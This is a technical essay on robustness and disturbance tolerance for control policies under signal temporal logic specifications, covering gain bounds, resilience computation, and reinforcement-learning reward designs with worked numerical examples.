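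In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) object more generally that robustness adds a fixed margin around completed runs and ignores the system's dynamics, whereas real disturbances affect how the state evolves. They propose measuring tolerance to disturbances directly, and call this tolerance resilience.

The objection seems right for anyone who wants a safety margin against wind, load or actuator error. Robustness is still useful, because robustness and one other number are often enough to bound the policy's tolerance.

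### Equal robustness, unequal tolerance

A very small system is enough to separate the two quantities. Its state x is a single number, perhaps a robot's sideways distance in metres from the middle of its lane. At each step the policy adds a correction u and the environment adds a disturbance d:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k)

The system starts at x = 0 and must always satisfy |x| ≤ 1. The policy is u = −(1 − a)x, where a is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Substituting it gives the closed loop:

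x(k+1) = a·x(k) + d(k)

So a is the share of any deviation that remains after one step. With a = 0 the policy removes a deviation in one step, and with a = 0.95 it removes 5% of the remaining deviation per step.

Without disturbance the state stays at 0 for every a. The nearest violation is 1 away, so the robustness is always 1. Now let the disturbance take any value between −ε and ε at each step. The worst choice is to push in the same direction every time, and after k steps the state has then reached

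ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹) = ε(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a)

This sum approaches ε/(1 − a) from below. The requirement therefore holds forever if ε ≤ 1 − a and eventually fails if ε is larger, so the tolerance is 1 − a.

| a | Policy | Robustness of the undisturbed run | Largest deviation per unit of disturbance | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u = −x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | u = −0.5x | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | u = −0.05x | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

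A steady push of 0.06 takes the state across the limit at step 35 if a = 0.95, but never moves it further than 0.12 if a = 0.5. If the requirement covers only the first 10 steps, the policy with a = 0.95 tolerates a steady push of about 0.12, because the deviation has less time to build up.

An engineer who chooses the policy with the higher robustness may even get the one that tolerates smaller disturbances. The policy u = 0.3 − x holds the robot 0.3 m off centre, so its undisturbed run has a robustness of only 0.7. But it removes every deviation in one step and tolerates disturbances up to 0.7, fourteen times as large as those tolerated by the policy with a = 0.95, which has a perfect robustness score.

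### Dividing robustness by gain

The fourth column of the table is the missing number. Call it the gain G. If the disturbance never exceeds ε, the disturbed run stays within Gε of the undisturbed one. When predicates use signed distances, the robustness value changes by no more than the run does. For an undisturbed run x⁰ and a disturbed run xᵈ, it follows that

ρ(φ, xᵈ) ≥ ρ(φ, x⁰) − dist(xᵈ, x⁰) ≥ ρ(φ, x⁰) − Gε

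The right-hand side is positive whenever ε < ρ(φ, x⁰)/G, and so

tolerance ≥ robustness / gain

Fainekos and Pappas already made this argument in the introduction to their paper. If all of a system's runs stay within δ of the nominal run despite disturbances or changed starting points, and the nominal run's robustness is greater than δ, then all the runs meet the specification. They used the argument to explain why robustness matters in practice, and left the engineer to find δ.

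Dividing the robustness by the gain also converts it into the units of the disturbance. If the corridor robot's run has a robustness of 0.1 m, and a sideways force moves the robot by at most 0.02 m per newton, the robot tolerates at least 5 N. Without the gain, we can't work out the tolerable force from the robustness.

The bound is exact in the table but often too low elsewhere. The gain covers the deviation in the worst direction at the worst moment, which may be harmless, for example when wind can only push the robot away from the wall. The robustness value may also be smaller than the robustness degree, and the provable gain may be much larger than the real one.

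How much larger depends on the method of proof. Akella and Ames prove a version of the bound that needs only two Lipschitz constants, L_f for the closed-loop dynamics and L_ρ for the robustness value. For a requirement that ends at time b,

tolerance ≥ ρ / (L_ρ · b · e^(L_f·b))

where ρ is the lowest undisturbed robustness over all starting states. The exponential comes from assuming that the loop always amplifies deviations as fast as L_f allows. Take the loop dx/dt = −x + d, which starts at 0 and must keep |x| ≤ 1. The state can never exceed the largest disturbance, so the tolerance is at least 1. But L_f = 1, and the same estimate applied to this run guarantees only 0.068 over 2 seconds and less than 0.000005 over 10. A Lipschitz constant cannot do better, because it is also 1 for dx/dt = x + d, where the state runs away from 0.

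For "always" requirements, Akella and Ames's method takes the direction of motion into account. It limits how fast the state may approach the boundary of the safe region, with the limit shrinking to zero at the boundary, and computes the smallest disturbance that could exceed this limit at any point. For dx/dt = −x + d, this gives a tolerance of 1, whatever the time horizon. On a simulated Segway with a conventional controller, it gave 0.89, and all 1,000 runs with random disturbances below that size met the requirement.

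But random tests like these are weak evidence. Suppose the lane-keeping policy with a = 0.95 meets independent random pushes spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, twice the range it tolerates. The pushes mostly cancel out, and the state has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a violation would require the state to move more than five standard deviations from its mean. A thousand short runs would very probably all pass. The policy fails only when the pushes keep the same sign for long enough, as they would in a steady crosswind.

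### A policy that nobody can read

In the examples so far, one can write down the closed loop and calculate the gain. Suppose instead that the lane-keeping policy is a black box which happens to contain this rule:

- if |x| ≤ 0.1, then u = −0.5x
- otherwise, u = +x

Near the centre, this policy is the same as the one with a = 0.5. Further out, its action has the wrong sign and doubles the deviation at every step. A designer would never write such a rule, but a learner could arrive at it if it rarely left the centre of the lane in training, because it would get little feedback on its actions further out.

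The undisturbed run again stays at 0 and scores 1. An engineer who analyses the loop near that run finds a gain of 2 and predicts a tolerance of 0.5. The true tolerance is 0.05. Pushes of up to 0.05 can never take the state past 0.1, because 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. With a steady push of 0.06, the state goes through

0, 0.06, 0.09, 0.105, 0.27, 0.60, 1.26

and leaves the lane at step 6.

Testing with small disturbances does not reveal the problem. Robustness drops below zero between disturbances of 0.05 and 0.06, but for every disturbance up to 0.05 the deviation is at most twice the disturbance, as the local analysis predicts, and the robustness of the disturbed runs stays at or above 0.9. Over that range, a graph of robustness against disturbance size would be a straight line from 1 to 0.9, and extending it would again give a tolerance of 0.5.

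The bound still holds, but no single gain G works for all disturbances to this policy, because the deviation grows without limit beyond 0.05. With an infinite gain, the formula guarantees only a tolerance of zero. Letting the gain depend on the size of the disturbance gives a better bound. Let γ(ε) be the greatest deviation that disturbances up to ε can cause. The policy then tolerates every disturbance size ε for which γ(ε) < ρ. Here γ(ε) = 2ε up to 0.05 and is infinite above it, which gives the correct tolerance of 0.05.

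But the gain γ has to be known, and simulations can only give a lower bound on it, because each run shows a possible deviation and not necessarily the largest. Dividing robustness by a measured gain can therefore overestimate the tolerance, as it does here by a factor of ten. A neural network with the common rectified-linear units is also a set of linear rules, each valid in its own region. Unlike the rule above, the network has no jumps between regions, but it can have a great many regions, and studying the few around the nominal run reveals nothing about the others.

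### The property that supplies a gain bound

Control theorists have a name for loops in which γ is finite and applies everywhere. A loop is incrementally input-to-state stable if any two of its runs, x and y, with disturbances d and e, satisfy

|x(k) − y(k)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, k) + γ(largest |d − e|)

*Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration* (2020) states the definition in essentially this form. The function β fades to zero over time, so the starting point gradually stops affecting the loop. The function γ is zero at zero and grows with the difference between the disturbances. If both runs start at the same point and e is zero, the inequality implies that the disturbed run always stays within γ(ε) of the undisturbed one. This bound is the δ that Fainekos and Pappas needed, and it does not grow with the length of the run.

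The lane-keeping loop with u = −(1 − a)x has the property, with β(r, k) = aᵏr and γ(r) = r/(1 − a). The black-box policy lacks it, and its undisturbed runs from 0.11 and 0.12 are 0.02 apart after one step and 0.04 apart after two.

Ordinary input-to-state stability is weaker than the incremental version. It limits a run's distance from a resting point rather than the distance between two runs, which is enough when the requirement is to stay near that point. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) proves it for loops whose neural part changes during operation, provided the changes obey certain conditions. In the resulting bound, the disturbance contributes at most a fixed constant times its peak. For a robot that follows a moving path, the incremental version is more useful because it compares the disturbed run with the intended run.

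It is hard to show that a control loop with a learned policy has either property. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for the incremental property in recurrent neural networks, which have an internal memory. For some architectures the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality, a constraint that standard software can solve, so designers can impose it on the controller from the start. Cleaveland and colleagues use the incremental property in their theory to limit how much riskier a perturbed system can be than the nominal one. In their experiments, where learned policies steered a model racing car and an underwater vehicle, they instead estimated the distance between runs from data.

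In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) compute gain bounds for feedback loops that contain large networks. One example is a spacecraft docking with another under a conventional controller plus a correction from a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The thrusters may be up to 5% stronger or weaker than commanded. The most exact method proves that the gain from added thrust to the state is at most 1.15, but it requires too much computation for deep networks. The new method, whose main computation does not grow with depth, proves a bound of 1.23. Older tests that summarise the whole network in a single number prove 1.79 at best. The guaranteed tolerance is robustness divided by gain, so for the same policy the best of these older tests guarantees about 31% less tolerance than the new method.

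This gain compares energies, meaning sums of squares over time, whereas the G of the bound compares peaks. Converting it to a bound on peaks gives a limit that grows with the duration of the disturbance. A thrust of 0.1 N that lasts one second moves the docking state by at most 0.12, counting metres and metres per second together. If the thrust can last 600 seconds, its energy norm is √600 ≈ 24.5 times as large, and the guaranteed limit rises to about 3. The bound therefore suits short pushes much better than persistent ones. It also requires the network's weights and a linear model of the spacecraft. The network in this example learned from labelled data, not by reinforcement learning.

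### Measuring tolerance directly

Saoud and colleagues skip the division and define tolerance as the quantity to compute. Their model is x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k), where f describes the whole closed loop. For a starting state x₀ and a formula φ, the resilience is

g(φ, x₀) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every run from x₀ with all components of d between −ε and ε satisfies φ }

and it is 0 if even the undisturbed run violates φ. They also mention a signed version, in which a negative number gives the largest disturbance under which every run still fails. For changes in parameters such as mass, which alter f itself, researchers usually search for the smallest harmful change by simulation.

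The formulas are in linear temporal logic over finite runs, a relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds. Two of the rules for combining them resemble those for robustness:

- g(φ ∧ ψ, x₀) = the smaller of g(φ, x₀) and g(ψ, x₀)
- g(φ ∨ ψ, x₀) ≥ the larger of g(φ, x₀) and g(ψ, x₀)

The rule for "and" is exact because all runs satisfy both parts exactly when all runs satisfy each part. The rule for "or" is not exact, since some disturbances may leave only φ true and others only ψ. Saoud and colleagues give an example in which the next state must lie in one of two boxes that share an edge, and the undisturbed state lands on that edge. Even the smallest disturbance can move the state out of either box, so the resilience is 0 for each box alone, but it is 0.5 for the two together. Robustness has the same problem with "or", as with the two antennas.

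For linear closed loops, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + d(k), and regions with flat sides, they compute the resilience exactly for two kinds of requirement. One is to be inside the region at a given step, and the other is to stay inside it for a given number of steps. It is easy to see why this works. Each flat side is an inequality c·x ≤ h. By step N, disturbances of size ε can raise c·x by at most

ε(‖c‖₁ + ‖cA‖₁ + … + ‖cAᴺ⁻¹‖₁)

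where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The tolerance for this side is the undisturbed run's distance from the limit, h − c·AᴺX₀ with X₀ the starting state, divided by the sum in brackets. That is robustness divided by gain again, now exact because the gain refers to one side at one step. The "and" rule then picks out the weakest side and step.

In one example from Saoud and colleagues, the state has two components and must lie in a box after three steps. From the starting state (−4, 6), the undisturbed run arrives at about (−3.18, 0.11), which is 0.316 inside the nearest edge at −3.5. Over three steps, disturbances can push the state toward that edge by as much as 2.71 times their size. Dividing 0.316 by 2.71 gives 0.1166, the resilience they report.

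Other cases allow only approximations. "Eventually" is an "or" over all the steps at which the event could happen, so the best single step gives a lower bound on the resilience, with no indication of how far it is below the true value. Saoud and colleagues therefore sample disturbances and solve the problem for those samples. For an electric motor that must reach a target range within three steps, this gives a resilience of 0.0485 with 99% confidence, though a few of 1,000 simulated runs at that disturbance level still missed the target.

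For nonlinear loops, they use two methods. One encloses the dynamics between two linear systems. The other uses an automated solver to check whether any disturbance of a given size can violate the formula, and narrows the size down by repeated halving. In a cruise-control example, the first method guarantees that the formula holds for disturbances up to 0.0042, and the second for disturbances up to 0.0121. Both figures are for the same car, and the first is lower because the method is coarser, so a reader who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the controller is fragile.

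### From measurement to design, and from steps to seconds

In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) treat the controller's parameters as unknowns and search for the values that give the greatest resilience. In the lane-keeping example, this search would select a = 0, the only value with a tolerance of 1. Maximising the robustness of the undisturbed run would not favour any value of a. For a linear system with a linear controller, they turn the search into an exact optimisation problem with polynomial constraints. For nonlinear systems and controllers, they sample disturbances, and the result holds with a stated probability.

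Their version for linear systems sets no limit on the control input, although real motors always have one. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds such limits and defines "effort" as the smallest input limit with which a controller can still meet the specification under a given disturbance. It also optimises a weighted combination of resilience and effort, and extends the exact results to linear systems whose dynamics change over time.

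The limit matters in the lane-keeping example because disturbances of up to ε can bring the state close to ε/(1 − a), where the correction (1 − a)|x| is close to ε for any a. If the robot can correct by at most 0.3 per step, no policy can withstand a steady push of more than 0.3 forever, even though the undisturbed run still scores 1.

In April 2026, Das and colleagues extended resilience to continuous time and to STL. For a linear loop, they first compute an envelope, a band around the undisturbed run that contains every disturbed run and widens in proportion to ε. They then calculate the STL robustness of a family of runs that fills the band, and increase ε while the lowest robustness stays positive. The resulting ε is meant as a lower bound on the resilience.

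The computed tolerance depends heavily on the width of the envelope. For an electric motor that must stay within safe limits for 20 seconds, the newer envelope gives a tolerance of 0.2089. An older method, which takes absolute values throughout and so loses the damping, gives 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a traffic example, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 m from a fire truck at a crossing, and the computed tolerance is an error of 2.09 m/s in the car's speed. In simulation, the car avoided the truck at that level and hit it when the error was 3 m/s.

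The envelope argument is convincing for "always" requirements, because a disturbed run coincides at each moment with some member of the family, and every member is safe at every moment. It is less convincing for "eventually" requirements, because each member may reach the target at a different time, and a disturbed run that moves from one member to another could miss the target each time while staying inside the envelope. Das and colleagues report a tolerance of 0.0187 for a motor that must reach a target between seconds 15 and 20. This is an "eventually" requirement, so the figure needs a further argument. Subtracting the greatest possible deviation from the nominal robustness, as in the gain bound, would cover both operators but would usually give a smaller number.

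All of these methods start from a model, and they differ in how much of it they need.

| Work | Result | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Akella and Ames | lower bound on tolerance | closed-loop equations, or at least their Lipschitz constant |
| Saoud and colleagues | exact tolerance for some linear cases, approximations otherwise | closed-loop equations |
| Ait Si and colleagues, 2025 | controller with the greatest tolerance | equations of the machine and the form of the controller |
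| Ait Si and colleagues, 2026 | the same under input limits, and the least effort | the same, plus the input limits |
| Das and colleagues | lower bound on tolerance in continuous time | linear closed-loop equations, or a linear approximation with a known error |
| Wang and colleagues | upper bound on the energy gain | linear model of the machine and the network's weights |

A team that has trained a policy in a simulator usually has the network's weights, but the simulator may be a large program with contacts, delays and look-up tables instead of a short equation. The sampling methods come closest to fitting this situation because they mainly need to compute the outcome of a chosen sequence of disturbances. If the team can only run the policy and watch, one failure at a disturbance of size ε proves that the tolerance is below ε. Passed tests don't establish a lower limit unless the team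 also assumes something about how the loop behaves between and beyond the disturbances it has tried.

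## Does training a policy for high robustness widen its margin?

A team that cannot calculate its policy's disturbance tolerance might try to increase it by using the robustness value as the training reward. This can raise robustness on the training runs, but whether the policy then tolerates larger disturbances depends on the conditions in those runs. For example, the lane-keeping policies u = −(1 − a)x all score 1 when the robot starts in the middle of its lane and nothing pushes it, so training only on such runs does not favor the most tolerant policy.

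### From one score per run to a reward per step

Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards that each depend on the current state and action. The robustness value is one number for a whole run, and because it is computed with minima and maxima, it can't be written as such a sum.

For the simplest requirements, adding one number to the state, the lowest margin so far, solves the problem if the learner receives every change in that number as a reward. In the earlier example, the corridor robot's margins over the 0.3 m limit were 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 m. The learner starts with 0.9 and then receives −0.4, −0.3 and 0. If later rewards count in full, the total is 0.2, which is the robustness of the run.

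Nested formulas need more memory. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that must at some point enter the region x > 3 and stay there for a set number of steps. If the agent is at x = 2, the best action depends on where it has just been and how much time is left, as well as on its current position.

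When a requirement covers a long period, its final robustness value also remains undetermined for most of the run. Monitoring software can compute an interval that must contain this value, but the interval is wide early in the run. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) therefore advises against using whole-episode robustness as a step reward. It instead evaluates short formulas over a sliding window to detect events such as "the car has kept a safe distance", and a small state machine turns these events into rewards.

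An earlier approach, from Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, uses no step rewards. It first trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At every step, an optimiser then tries many action sequences on this learned model, picks the one whose predicted run has the highest robustness, and carries out only its first action. In the cart-pole task, the cart had to stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12° of vertical. With a planning horizon of 10 steps, the controller came close to the maximum robustness of 0.1, which is the distance from a perfectly centred cart to the limit. Once a controller reaches this maximum, its robustness score does not measure how well it would recover from a push.

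### An early method: remember the last few states

Aksaray and colleagues keep the ordinary learning algorithm and change the state and the reward. Their method works in four steps.

1. Divide the space into cells and give the agent a finite set of moves. The agent does not know the probabilities with which a move leads to each neighbouring cell.
2. Write the requirement as □[0,T] φ or ◇[0,T] φ, where the inner formula φ covers only a short stretch of time. "Visit regions A and B every 3 minutes for 10 minutes" becomes □[0,7](◇[0,3] A ∧ ◇[0,3] B), and its inner part covers 3 minutes.
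3. Replace the current cell by the list of the last τ cells, where τ is long enough to evaluate φ. The agent can now score φ at every step.
4. Turn these scores into rewards whose sum approximates the outer maximum or minimum, and learn from them.

For the last step they use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each state s and action a. After each move to a new state s′ with reward r, it updates the entry:

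Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

The rewards rest on an approximation of the maximum of n numbers:

max ≤ (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)) ≤ max + (ln n)/β

The sum inside the logarithm can be split into one term per step. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on this approach. Without an allowance for delay, the reward at each step is e^(βρ) for "eventually" and −e^(−βρ) for "always", where ρ is the robustness of φ over the remembered cells. Suppose ρ is −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 at three successive steps, and β = 10. The rewards for "eventually" are about 0.007, 2.7 and 54.6. The logarithm of their sum, divided by 10, is 0.405, close to the true maximum of 0.4.

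A larger β makes the approximation tighter but the rewards more extreme. With β = 10 and 100 steps, the error can reach 0.46, more than twice the corridor robot's margin of 0.2 m. With β = 50, the value Wang and colleagues use, the error is at most 0.09, but a score of 0.2 gives a reward of about 22,000 and a score of −0.2 gives 0.00005.

Including the history also takes more memory, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with τ. In one of their experiments, a robot with five actions moves on a 6 × 6 grid. Their table had more than 12,000 entries, whereas one without history would have had 180.

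### A method of 2026: track what remains to be done

Most of a stored history is irrelevant to the formula. If a robot must return to a region within one second of leaving it, the learner needs to know only whether that deadline is running and how long it has been running. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the formula into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, that keeps this record. The learner sees the record as part of its state and receives a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, meaning nothing is overdue or pending.

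In the worked example, the target region runs from 3 to 5. From some moment on, the agent must return within 1 time unit whenever it is outside the region. Readings near the border count as partly inside and partly outside, as if the sensor were noisy. A reading on the border is inside with probability 0.5, and one 0.1 further in is inside with probability 0.6. The maximum reward per step is 0.1.

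| Time since last reading | Position | What happens in the record | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | The agent declares that the rule applies from now on. | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | The agent is outside with probability 0.4. Half of this weight starts a deadline, and the other half keeps watch for later exits. | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | The agent is on the border. Half of the first deadline's weight of 0.2 counts as met, and a second deadline with weight 0.2 starts. | 0.07 |
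| 0.3 | 3.8 | The agent is well inside. The second deadline is met, but the rest of the first is now 1.2 old and has failed. | 0.09 |

The agent loses reward near the border, even when it is inside. This gives it a reason to keep a margin without computing the robustness of the whole run. Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy that maximizes total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof uses a special discounting rule, which they replaced with a standard one in the experiments.

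One paper tested a reward machine on five simulated tasks, from cart-pole to a robotic hand. A position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3. After each visit to one of these regions, it had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps, and it always had to stay between −6 and 6. After 400,000 training steps, policies trained with the reward machine satisfied this specification in all or nearly all runs. Policies trained directly on robustness did much worse, whether they used 5, 50 or 500 past readings or a recurrent network.

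One comparison in this study comes close to isolating the effect of a margin in the reward. When the researchers replaced the gradual border with a sharp one, the satisfaction rate barely changed, but the runs usually had lower robustness. So the gradual border did teach the policies to keep a greater distance. However, the researchers simulated sensor noise only when calculating the reward, and they added no disturbances to the machines in the tests. They also counted every negative score as zero in the averages, so the averages don't show how badly the failed runs failed.

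### Staying inside a moving region

Another 2026 method removes the formula from training altogether. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* starts by computing a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that every run inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is

k (r(t) − |x(t) − c(t)|)

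where k is a positive constant. The reward is largest at the centre, zero at the wall and negative outside. The policy needs to know only its state and the time.

If a run stays at least 0.2 m from the wall, every run within 0.2 m of it also stays in the tube and satisfies the formula. The lowest value of the reward, divided by k, therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as the robustness value. But the learner maximises the sum of the rewards, so it can offset a short excursion by staying better centred at other times.

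In a cart-pole simulation, the policy had to swing the pole up within 5 seconds, bring the cart to between 4 and 5 on the track from second 10 to second 12, and then move it to the other side. The run satisfied the specification but briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12. The researchers consider the smooth recovery an advantage because some conventional tube controllers break down mathematically at the tube's wall, but they acknowledge that such an excursion could cause a collision. They say the approach can handle disturbances but report no test with an added disturbance.

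### Why the minimum is a poor teacher

Suppose a one-minute run with 600 readings comes within 0.1 m of the wall at reading 50 and stays at least 0.5 m away otherwise. Its robustness depends only on reading 50. A policy that drives better or somewhat worse at all the other readings gets the same score. The learning signal is therefore sparse, and the learner has to discover which of 600 actions to change. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write that poor rewards commonly lead to long stretches of useless exploration and to policies stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score.

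Researchers have replaced the minimum with functions that respond to every moment. A smooth minimum uses the same logarithm as before:

−(1/k) ln(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ))

An averaged variant takes the ordinary mean for "always". The 2019 paper on arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, which scales all margins to between −1 and 1, treats satisfied and violated rules differently. If all n margins of an "and" or "always" are positive, the score is

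((1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) … (1 + xₙ))^(1/n) − 1

and otherwise it is the sum of the negative margins divided by n.

The table applies these rules to three runs that must satisfy a condition at four moments. The smooth minimum uses k = 10.

| Score | Margins 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | Margins 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Margins 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Smooth minimum | 0.008 | 0.061 | −0.012 |
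| Arithmetic mean | 0.3775 | 0.2 | 0.3725 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.359 | 0.2 | −0.0025 |

Both means score the first run higher than the second, although a shift of just over 0.01 makes the first run violate the rule and the second can tolerate a shift of almost 0.2. The arithmetic mean also gives a high score to the third run, which violates the rule. The arithmetic-geometric mean keeps the correct sign, so a positive score implies that the run satisfies the formula. But the size of the score is no longer the distance to violation, since a run with a true margin of 0.01 can score 0.359.

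The smooth minimum is the safest of these replacements for "and" and "always" because it never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive score is still a valid radius for the tube around the run. However, the score can be far too low. With k = 1, the worst of the four moments gets 35% of the weight and each of the others gets 22%, but the first run scores −1.03 even though it satisfies the rule. With k = 10, the score is much more accurate, but the worst moment gets 98% of the weight, which brings back most of the sparseness.

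For "or" and "eventually", the matching smooth maximum can instead exceed the true maximum, so a run that just misses its target may get a positive score. Averaging the margins, with each margin x weighted in proportion to e^(kx), avoids this because a weighted average can't exceed the largest margin.

Cumulative variants address another weakness of "eventually", whose score reflects only the best moment. They add up the positive margins over the whole window, so the agent earns more the longer it stays in the target. The sum is positive exactly when the agent is inside the target at some moment, so its sign still shows whether the agent satisfied the specification. But its size no longer measures distance to the target's boundary, because ten steps at a depth of 0.05 m add up to 0.5 m.

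*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) compares maximising the minimum robustness with maximising the average on two connected water tanks, using a conventional optimiser instead of a learner. The level in the first tank had to be at least 1 during two periods of 72 seconds, and the total amount of pumping was limited. Maximising the minimum gave a run with a robustness degree of 0.215. Maximising the average gave higher levels for most of both periods but a degree of exactly 0, because the level touched the limit at one moment. Without an extra constraint, the optimiser could have let the level drop below the limit. The averaged run could tolerate a larger disturbance than the other run in the middle of a period, but a smaller one at the worst moment. Lindemann and Dimarogonas suggest using the minimum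 for safety-critical systems and the average for softer requirements, which seems right.

One can also train on a smooth or averaged score, which gives the learner a richer signal, and then report the ordinary robustness value of the finished policy, for which the guarantee still holds.

### Average, probability or worst case

Even if robustness is computed exactly, we still have to choose what to maximise when runs are random. For example, policy A might score 1.0 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the other 10%, while policy B always scores 0.3.

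| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0.85 | 0.3 | A |
| Probability of satisfaction | 90% | 100% | B |
| Worst-case robustness | −0.5 | 0.3 | B |

Policy A violates the rule one time in ten despite its high average robustness. Bozkurt and colleagues reject expected robustness as an objective for this reason and maximise the probability of satisfaction instead. But that probability doesn't measure the margin, so a policy that always scores 0.001 would tie with policy B. Worst-case robustness shows whether the rule is satisfied and by how much, although a single unusual run can determine it. Measures of tail risk lie between the average and the worst case.

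The exponential rewards from the early method do not maximise expected robustness exactly, because the learner averages the exponentials without then taking the logarithm. As a result, training favours the safe policy, B, when the formula's outermost operator is "always", and the risky policy, A, when it is "eventually". If one step determines each run's score and β = 10, the average reward for "always" is −14.8 under A and −0.05 under B. For "eventually", it is about 19,800 under A and 20 under B.

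### Training for robustness in time

Wang and colleagues want policies whose runs still satisfy the formula when everything happens a few steps late. They use the left time robustness of Donzé and Maler, which measures how much delay a finished run can tolerate and still satisfy the formula. Their two objectives are the probability that this time robustness reaches a threshold δ and the expected robustness value under the worst delay up to δ. To evaluate them, the learner must remember δ additional cells.

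In simulation, a warehouse robot had to reach a storage area within 14 steps and stay there for at least 2. After 10,000 training episodes for the first objective, 96.7% of 1,000 runs satisfied the formula, and 96.3% would still have done so with a delay of up to 2 steps. The average run could tolerate a delay of almost 9 steps. A patrol task, in which the robot had to visit two places every 3 steps, was much harder; 64.8% of the runs satisfied it, and 55% had the required tolerance of one step.

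These results do not establish that training widened the margin in time, because the study has no comparison with a policy trained for ordinary robustness. The researchers also did not simulate any delays. They computed the effect by shifting finished runs, and a delay inside the control loop can do much more harm. Take the lane-keeping policy u = −x, which tolerates larger pushes than any other. Its undisturbed run stays at 0, so shifting it in time changes nothing. But if the policy receives each position one step late, a single push of 0.1 sends the robot through

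0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, …

forever. Further pushes in time with this swing, however small, eventually drive it out of the lane.

The reward for the first objective has another weakness. It depends only on whether each step passes or fails, and for "always" and a large β the learner in effect minimises the average number of failing steps. A policy that fails at one step in every run, and so never satisfies the formula, then scores better than one that fails at 20 steps in a tenth of its runs and at none in the rest. Wang and colleagues state that their approximation converges to the policy with the highest probability of success as β grows. This is true if every run is the same, but the example shows that it can fail when runs are random.

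### A policy under disturbances it had not met

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* tests a policy under disturbances absent from its training. The policy controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 and must keep the airspeed close to a target, for instance within 5% during the last 10 seconds of a one-minute flight. Hani Beirami and M M Manjurul Islam trained it with proximal policy optimisation on the nominal aircraft, then tested it without retraining in four increasingly difficult scenarios, with 20 runs each. The hardest scenario combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, sensor noise, a delay and a sudden change in the target speed.

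The reward penalises the relative speed error and abrupt throttle changes, and adds a bonus when the error is at most 5%. It doesn't use STL, but the requirement's margin is 0.05 minus the error, so penalising the error is the same as rewarding the margin, apart from a constant. In effect, the policy was trained largely on the average margin over the whole flight, so this experiment is a rough test of averaged robustness as a reward.

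| Scenario | Allowed error and period | Runs that satisfy the rule | Mean robustness | Mean of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, last 10 s | 100% | 0.044 | 0.6% |
| Mild | 4%, last 8 s | 100% | 0.030 | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 3%, last 6 s | 90% | 0.016 | 1.4% |
| Strong | 2%, last 5 s | 60% | 0.006 | 1.4% |

The last column follows from the allowed error and robustness columns, because the robustness of a run is the allowed error minus the largest error in the period. It shows that the drop from 100% to 60% reflects a stricter requirement as well as the disturbances. The mean largest error did not grow between the moderate and the strong scenario. Had the limit stayed at 5%, the mean robustness in the strong scenario would have been 0.036 over the last 5 seconds. The policy therefore lost only a small part of its original margin on average, although individual runs may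 have lost more.

The study also tested two filters that adjust the policy's throttle commands during flight. In the strong scenario, both had a reported mean robustness of 0.017, but one satisfied the rule in 75% of runs and the other in 95%. These numbers cannot all be right. With an allowed error of 2%, no run can score more than 0.02, so a controller that fails in 5 of 20 runs cannot average more than 0.015. The comparison is therefore not a reliable example of how similar averages can conceal different failure rates. A difference as large as 15 versus 19 successes in 20 runs would also arise by chance almost one time in five.

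### Putting the disturbances into training

Two common methods directly train a policy to handle disturbances. In a randomised simulator, each training run has different physical parameters or disturbances, such as mass, friction or wind, and the learner maximises its average score. In adversarial training, a second learner or an optimiser chooses disturbances within a set limit to make the policy fail, and the policy learns to withstand them. Either method can use robustness as the score.

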